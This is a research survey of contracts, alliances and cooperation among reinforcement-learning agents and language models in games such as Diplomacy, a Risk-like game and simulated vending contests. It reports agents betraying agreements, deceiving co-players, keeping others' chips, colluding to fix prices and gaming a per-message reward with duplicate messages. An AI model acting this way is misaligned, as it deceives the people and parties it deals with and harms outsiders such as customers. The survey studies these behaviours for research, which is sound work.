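How much contracts help in practice depends on whether anything can enforce them. Courts enforce many agreements between companies, and software can enforce some agreements between programs. Even an enforceable contract may not cover everything that matters. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of language models negotiate contracts in a board game where each player needed chips from the other to reach a goal. On boards where neither could finish alone, both players finished in 61% of games without contracts. With contracts,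 both finished in 79% of games when a program carried out the agreed terms, but in 46% when another language model interpreted an agreement written in ordinary language.

The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and on average neither covered enough to finish. Players with a contract in ordinary language made fewer additional trades, often saying that the contract made them unnecessary. An incomplete contract can therefore be worse than having none if players treat it as complete.

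### Promises that players can break

The rules of Diplomacy don't enforce agreements, so the game is a good test of whether players can enforce them themselves. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues started with binding agreements and then let agents break them. They froze the networks of agents trained with the method of Anthony and colleagues, and added two ways to negotiate about the next turn.

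In the simpler protocol, two players could agree to peace, meaning that neither would attack the other's units or enter its supply centres. In the other, a player could propose exact orders for itself and another player. Each player then chose one of the proposals involving it, and a proposal took effect if both players chose it.

To judge a proposal, an agent simulated how the next turn might go with and without it. It looked for deals with a high value of

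(A's gain over no deal) × (B's gain over no deal)

The Nash bargaining solution picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, so it favours deals that benefit both sides over deals that give one side nearly everything. For example, gains of 0.04 and 0.04 have a higher product than gains of 0.07 and 0.01, although both pairs add up to 0.08.

When agreements were binding, agents that negotiated exact orders won up to 2.49 times as often as those that could not negotiate. Peace agreements alone raised the win rate by up to 56%. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators.

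Kramár and colleagues then introduced deviators, which signed agreements but were free to break them. The simplest kind chose its moves as if it had signed nothing. A more sophisticated kind assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and looked for the best move in response. This second kind won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators.

The team tried two defences. One kind of agent stopped negotiating with any player that had broken an agreement with it. The other kind, the sanctioning agent, also spent the rest of the game choosing moves that maximised V_i − V_j, its own estimated chance of winning minus the offender's. Both defences reduced the advantage of breaking agreements. When sanctioning agents were in the majority, they won more often than deviators.

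A cleverer deviator could wait for the right moment. The team built one that kept its agreements until the immediate gain from a betrayal was large enough and the other players had become too weak to retaliate. It tuned both thresholds over many games against six sanctioning agents:

| | Peace agreements | Agreements on exact orders |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
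| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 | 110 |
| Wins in games with a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Overall advantage in win rate | 1.7% | 1.0% |

A deviator's best strategy was to be honest almost all the time and cheat near the end, as human Diplomacy players sometimes do.

This partly answers the objection about enforcement, because the players themselves punished cheats. But the designers had programmed the players to punish, and learning played only a small part, since the networks were frozen and the deviator tuned just two numbers. Punishing also puts the punisher at some disadvantage. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of agents that punish cheats is only close to an equilibrium, so agents that kept learning might gradually stop punishing or start to cheat. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or reputations, might be needed to prevent this.

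### Contracts that transfer rewards

A contract can also leave players free to act as they like but change what they earn. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied contracts of this type. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between the agents, and the rule takes effect if all of them accept. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract that makes a defector pay the other player 1.5 is enough:

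| Actions | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

With the contract, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Both players also prefer to sign, because rejecting the contract leads to mutual defection.

Christoffersen and colleagues criticise the contracts of Hughes and colleagues for covering only exchanges that benefit every signer directly. In Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, an agent has no reason to sign a promise to clean, because cleaning earns no reward. It would sign if the others gave it some of their reward in return.

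The criticism has less force in Gifting, where both signers gain from the exchange itself, than in Odd One Out. If C always plays 0 in Odd One Out, a contract for a single round can make A and B both match C, which gives each of them 1/3. Together they would earn more if one of them played 1 and won the whole prize, but the other would get nothing. If they instead sign a contract to split any winnings equally, each gets 1/2 when they choose different actions. Neither then gains by switching, because they would get 1/3 each if both played 0 and nothing if both played 1.

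A contract covering several rounds can achieve the same by having the players take turns. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, tested this in a two-player game where both players get 0 if they choose the same action, and one gets 2 and the other −1 if they choose different actions. No agreement about a single round helps both. When agents could commit to several rounds, they learned to take turns getting the 2, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round.

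Their method also changes how agents agree. Each agent proposes only its own action, sees what the others propose, then decides whether to commit. The proposals bind the agents if everybody commits. The learning rule accounts for how a proposal affects the others' decisions to commit, so these agents are not naive learners. An optional extra term penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off.

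### Learning which contracts to sign

Reward transfers raise the same training problem as penalties, because agents cannot judge a contract until they have learned to play under it. Christoffersen and colleagues trained their agents in two phases. First, the environment imposed random contracts and the agents learned to play under each. Then the team froze that learned play and trained the agents to propose and accept contracts. The first phase serves much the same purpose as forced offers in Gifting.

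Groups of two, four and eight agents reached full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with standard training, without these phases. Standard training was not enough in larger versions of Cleanup. In the three more complex games the team tested, agents with two-phase training almost always earned at least as much in total as a single program that controlled all of them.

Whether agents reach an agreement depends heavily on which contracts the designers allow. Christoffersen and colleagues gave each game a small family of contracts with one adjustable number, such as the payment for each piece of rubbish removed from the river. When Zhu and colleagues ran the two-phase method on the Prisoner's Dilemma without a contract family and rules designed for that game, the agents found no contract that both would accept and always defected.

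### Rewarding co-players without a contract

Agents can also reward each other without a contract. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), each agent learns a function that gives rewards to its co-players based on what they do. The agent adjusts this function by working out how the rewards will change what its co-players learn, and how that will affect its own reward from the game, which makes the method a form of opponent shaping.

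*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) found that such learned payments can stop working when the game's rewards change in size, even if the dilemma stays the same. In the paper's own method, DRIVE, agents compare rewards and adjust them by the difference. If one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma keeps exploiting the other, the adjustment swaps their payoffs, so the defector gets S and the cooperator gets T. Cooperating is then always better. DRIVE maintained cooperation through most changes in reward and recovered quickly when rewards briefly shrank to almost nothing.

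The swap would also solve the alliance dilemma if A and B compared rewards only with each other. With C always playing 0, they would learn to cooperate in both Matching and Odd One Out. But if C took part too, the method would work against the alliance, because DRIVE penalises an agent for doing better than its worst-off neighbour, and an alliance always creates a worse-off neighbour. In Matching, two steady allies earn 1/2 each and C earns 0, so comparing rewards with C would reduce each ally's reward to 0.

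DRIVE also depends on agents reporting honestly, although they no longer need to trust each other's promises. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could send false reports and cause others to be penalised unfairly. If no agent follows the protocol, they are all ordinary naive learners again.

### The player left out

Most of the general-sum methods require everyone's consent. Any agent can reject a contract in Christoffersen and colleagues' method, and one refusal cancels the joint plan in Zhu and colleagues' method. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed contracts and voted on them, and then all the models also had to accept the winning contract. Contracts there raised the average payoff from 7% to 80% of the way between universal defection and full cooperation.

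Requiring unanimous consent to contracts protects outsiders but rules out alliances. In a zero-sum game, no contract can make all the players better off, so if A and B both gain from a deal, C loses and would veto it. Contracts produced alliances in Gifting because two players could sign without the third's consent.

For the same reason, the main theoretical result about reward transfers is little help here. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, with a sufficiently rich choice of contracts and a single proposer, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players the highest possible total. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player would gain by changing strategy at any point in the game. But every outcome of a zero-sum game has the highest possible total, including one in which C gets nothing. Even in general-sum games, the proposer can keep the entire gain and leave the others no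 better off than without a contract. The guarantee no longer holds if several agents can propose contracts.

Agents can share gains more evenly when they bargain over them. Gemp and colleagues report that agents trained by reinforcement learning to negotiate over teams received shares similar to their power indices, which measure how much a team depends on each member. But this fairness applies only within the team, because outsiders have no share to negotiate.

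Agents do worse when they are left out of contracts. In Gifting, the agent that could not sign fell from 1/3 to 0. In Diplomacy, the negotiators' advantage was greatest when they had the most partners, so the 2.49 figure should apply to six negotiators and one outsider. If every game has one winner, the outsider wins about 6% of games and each negotiator about 16%. An equal share would be 14%, so the outsider loses more than half of its chances, while each negotiator gains little.

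Giving everyone access to contracts lets the outsider compete for a place in an alliance, but any pair still leaves out one of the three players. If players can also transfer rewards, no alliance is safe from a better offer. Suppose A and B split the prize equally. C can offer A 60% of the prize and keep 40%, which leaves both better off. B can then offer C half, and so on without end, because under any division some two players together get less than the whole prize and could take all of it. A binding contract stops this cycle only while the contract is in force.

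## Do language-model agents form alliances?

The agents in Gifting began by moving at random, and they stopped giving gifts before they could learn whether anyone would repay them. Language models, by contrast, have already been trained to predict human writing, which is full of bargains, favours and betrayals, and then to follow instructions. Such a model can offer another player a pact on its first turn, and a co-player of the same kind will understand the offer. Piche and colleagues also contrast small networks that start with no prior knowledge with language models that start with human-like social norms.

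These habits might help two players get past the stage at which naive learners fail to form an alliance. The habits may not last, though, because a language model that keeps learning from its own reward alone is again a naive learner.

### A conquest game with private talks

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a four-player game modelled on the board game Risk. Ten of the map's 12 territories form four regions, and the other two are chokepoints that connect regions diagonally. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to reach its goal wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border.

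On each turn, a player receives new troops, may attack its neighbours, and may open one private conversation of up to eight messages. It may also place up to two extra troops on another player's territory. These extra troops work much like the chips in Gifting. The sender cannot use them at home, so the only disadvantage of sending them is that they strengthen a rival. The rules do not enforce deals between players.

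The players were six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families, some of them much stronger than others. The team ran over 1,100 games in all. In one set of experiments, it filled the seats at 162 starting positions with randomly chosen models and recorded how often one particular player won. It then replayed the same positions with one change to that player:

| Change to one player | Win rate | p-value |
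|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Instruction to keep a single partner | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Instruction to bargain harder | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Instruction to ask others for troops | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Instruction to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. The drop with a single partner could easily be chance. The other four results each pass the usual 0.05 threshold, but none would pass the 0.01 threshold that a strict correction for five comparisons requires. The differences are all in the direction the team expected, so the results are suggestive, though less firm than the separate p-values make them look.

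A player that could not negotiate lost almost half of its wins. If every game had a winner, the other three players gained about 3 percentage points each. The agent without contracts in Gifting and the outsider in Diplomacy also did worse when the others could make deals. But in the four-player game, a player can also talk to learn what lies beyond its borders, or to persuade a neighbour to attack somebody else. The win rates don't separate these benefits from those of a lasting alliance, and O'Neill and colleagues did not measure whether both partners in a deal improved their chances.

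The agents also had a strong hint, because their instructions listed a tool named "collude" and described it as a way to form alliances and propose mutually beneficial deals. The A2C agents in Gifting, by contrast, had to discover for themselves that an exchange was possible.

### How well models keep their promises

The team also ran 82 games in which one person played against three models, then replayed the same positions with a model in the person's seat.

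| | People | Mixed models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Talks that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops from others, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

The paper's introduction and full table of results put the share of talks in which people reached a deal at 73.5%, but the main text puts it at 83.5%. The lower figure is probably right, since it appears twice, once with its margin of error. People reached deals less often than the models on either figure.

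People also bargained harder. They received almost six promises of troops for each one they made, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made about two for each one it received. Gemini still won about as often as people did, so making more promises than it received can't have lowered its win rate much, at least against these opponents.

O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable partners than the models. Their data support this only for the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between people and the mixed models, 65.4% against 70.2%, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

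The team measured reliability by having GPT-5.2 pick out the promises in each conversation and a program check them against the player's later moves. GPT-5.2 also read the private reasons that models gave for their messages, and judged that the mixed models tried to deceive in 20% of their conversations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 31%. Gemini still kept more of its promises, which is possible because a player can hide its goal without breaking an explicit agreement.

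Deception seems to have helped the players who used it. Players instructed to deceive did so in 83% of their talks, and the share of agreements they kept fell from 71% to 62%. They still reached agreements in 94% of their talks, the same as before, and won more games. Their co-players evidently kept making deals with them, whereas the agents that Kramár and colleagues built to refuse deals with cheats would have stopped. The games averaged only about eight rounds, which left little time to notice a betrayal and punish it. Only one player in each game had this instruction, and if all four had it, they might soon put little trust in one another's promises.

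By contrast, players instructed to keep a single partner honoured 77% of their agreements and used deception in only 7% of their talks, but they won no more often.

### Other contests between several models

In January 2026, a contributor to an online forum reported 162 games of So Long Sucker, a 1950 game in which players make and break deals, played by language models. In the longest version, Gemini 3 Flash won 90% of the games against GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. It often offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and then kept them. In 16 games between four copies of Gemini, the copies never mentioned the bank and instead discussed a "rotation protocol" for taking turns. The contributor concluded that Gemini exploits weaker players and cooperates with its equals.

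The games are weak evidence for that conclusion. The case for cooperation rests largely on counts of phrases, such as 377 mentions of the rotation protocol, which don't measure how often one player helped another or kept a promise. The contributor also notes that each copy of Gemini won about a quarter of the games, but four copies of one model must average 25% however they treat each other. In the mixed games, Gemini may have won by keeping better track of the board. A reader who played against the models found that Kimi K2 kept losing track of who held which chips and who was still in the game.

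Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has several newer models run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and lets them email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which began to coordinate prices after learning that they would compete on the same street. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller, which is greed in the same sense as in Odd One Out.

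Language-model agents don't always collude. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude in four such games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Four games are too few to tell whether the newer models are less inclined to collude or whether the contests went differently.

An alliance, as defined here, leaves out some of the players. A price agreement between all the sellers doesn't qualify when the customers are simulated, because the sellers are then the only players. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* comes closer, because its three sellers faced three buyers that were also language models. Every model tested used private messages to agree on minimum prices. But the roles already determined the sides, so the auctions provide little evidence about how players choose allies.

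### Does reward training wear the habits away?

None of the models in these contests learned from reward while playing. Piche and colleagues instead trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in pairs on three games, with each player learning only from its own reward. One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models could not just recall what people have written about it. In another, players divided hats, books and balls without exchanging messages.

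The third game, Trust-and-Split, lets players talk. In each round, two players divide ten coins, and each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their claims. Over many rounds, each player holds the winning hand about half the time.

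If both players name their hands truthfully and leave all the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 per round. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each and average 27.5. The rules also give the payoffs when only one of them is greedy:

| R | T | S | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5 | 25 | 27.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Trust-and-Split is a Prisoner's Dilemma with little temptation to defect. A player gains only 2.5 by defecting, whatever its partner does, and each player gets 22.5 less if both defect than if both cooperate.

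Even so, naive training ended in mutual greed. The models still told each other their hands honestly, but then each claimed all the coins. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model started above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the two games about dividing items, the Qwen models did better than greedy play for a while before becoming greedy too, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went directly to greedy play. Training on games of random length made no difference, so knowing which round is last doesn't explain the result.

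Reward training can also teach a model to exploit others through language. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. For example, when the small model held scissors and the larger model held rock, the small model would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this.

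With Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method the team used instead, pairs averaged 41.6 in Trust-and-Split. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, they averaged 2.96, compared with 1.0 when the team removed only the method's shaping term. The method isn't dependable yet, since two of the eight main runs still ended with greedy play, and all three runs with Olmo 3, a model from another family, ended up producing malformed text.

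### Training for other purposes

The further training that developers give models before release may also affect cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du et al., 2026) compared seven families of models at three stages: the base model, which has only learned to predict text; a version that has also learned to imitate example answers; and a final version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds.

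In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each player could pay to benefit the other two, the base models did so 54% of the time at the most favourable payoffs. This fell to 16% after imitation training and 12% after the final stage, so most of the drop came before any training on rewards. Across six games, extending the visible history from 2 rounds to 40 also lowered cooperation, by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 in the imitation-trained models and 11 in the final ones.

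The base models may not have had much of a cooperative habit for training to remove. In that Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated 53% to 54% of the time at all four payoff levels, which looks much like picking between two labels almost at random. This explanation doesn't fit every game. In one where a single volunteer must give up some payoff to provide a benefit that everyone shares, the base models volunteered 70% to 81% of the time and the final versions only 34% to 46%. None of this training aimed at winning the games, so it is a poor guide to what further training on game rewards would do.

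In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a large Qwen model on seven-player Diplomacy with messages, rewarding it mainly for gaining supply centres. In the one run that succeeded, the model wrote more about building coalitions and dividing the map into spheres of influence as training went on. People were then asked to pick which of two excerpts came from later in training. They were right 75% of the time when told to look for coalition-building, 27 percentage points higher than without the hint.

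But more talk of coalitions doesn't necessarily mean more alliances. The reward included a small bonus for each message, and the model learned to send duplicates. It even began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Yan and colleagues measured the model's language and score, but not how many of its promises it kept.

Experiments on two-party bargaining suggest that the effect of training a model with rewards depends on what the reward measures. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a mid-sized model learned to bargain persuasively and captured more of the gains from trade than far larger models. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a model became less selective about its deals because its reward for a bad deal was no lower than for walking away. Neither change would obviously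 make a model a better ally.

### Habits that came from elsewhere

Hughes and colleagues concluded that naive learners can adapt to reciprocity but cannot create it. The deals in *Cooperate to Compete* don't contradict this, because the models already tended to reciprocate and did not learn to do so by winning games. The deals also don't repeat the original failure, because nobody had trained the models on that game's outcome.

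Piche and colleagues came closer to testing this. Their models could cooperate to some extent at the start but lost that ability when both players were naively trained together, much as players stop giving in the one-chip version of Gifting. But these language models played in pairs, where a betrayed player has no other partner to choose. In a four-player game, a betrayed player could make its next offer to someone else, and a reputation for cheating might harm the cheater more.

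O'Neill and colleagues propose training agents in their own game, although they doubt that self-play would prepare the agents for varied opponents. They already count the deals agents make and the promises they keep, so comparing these counts before and after training would show whether agents still do both when they are rewarded only for winning.
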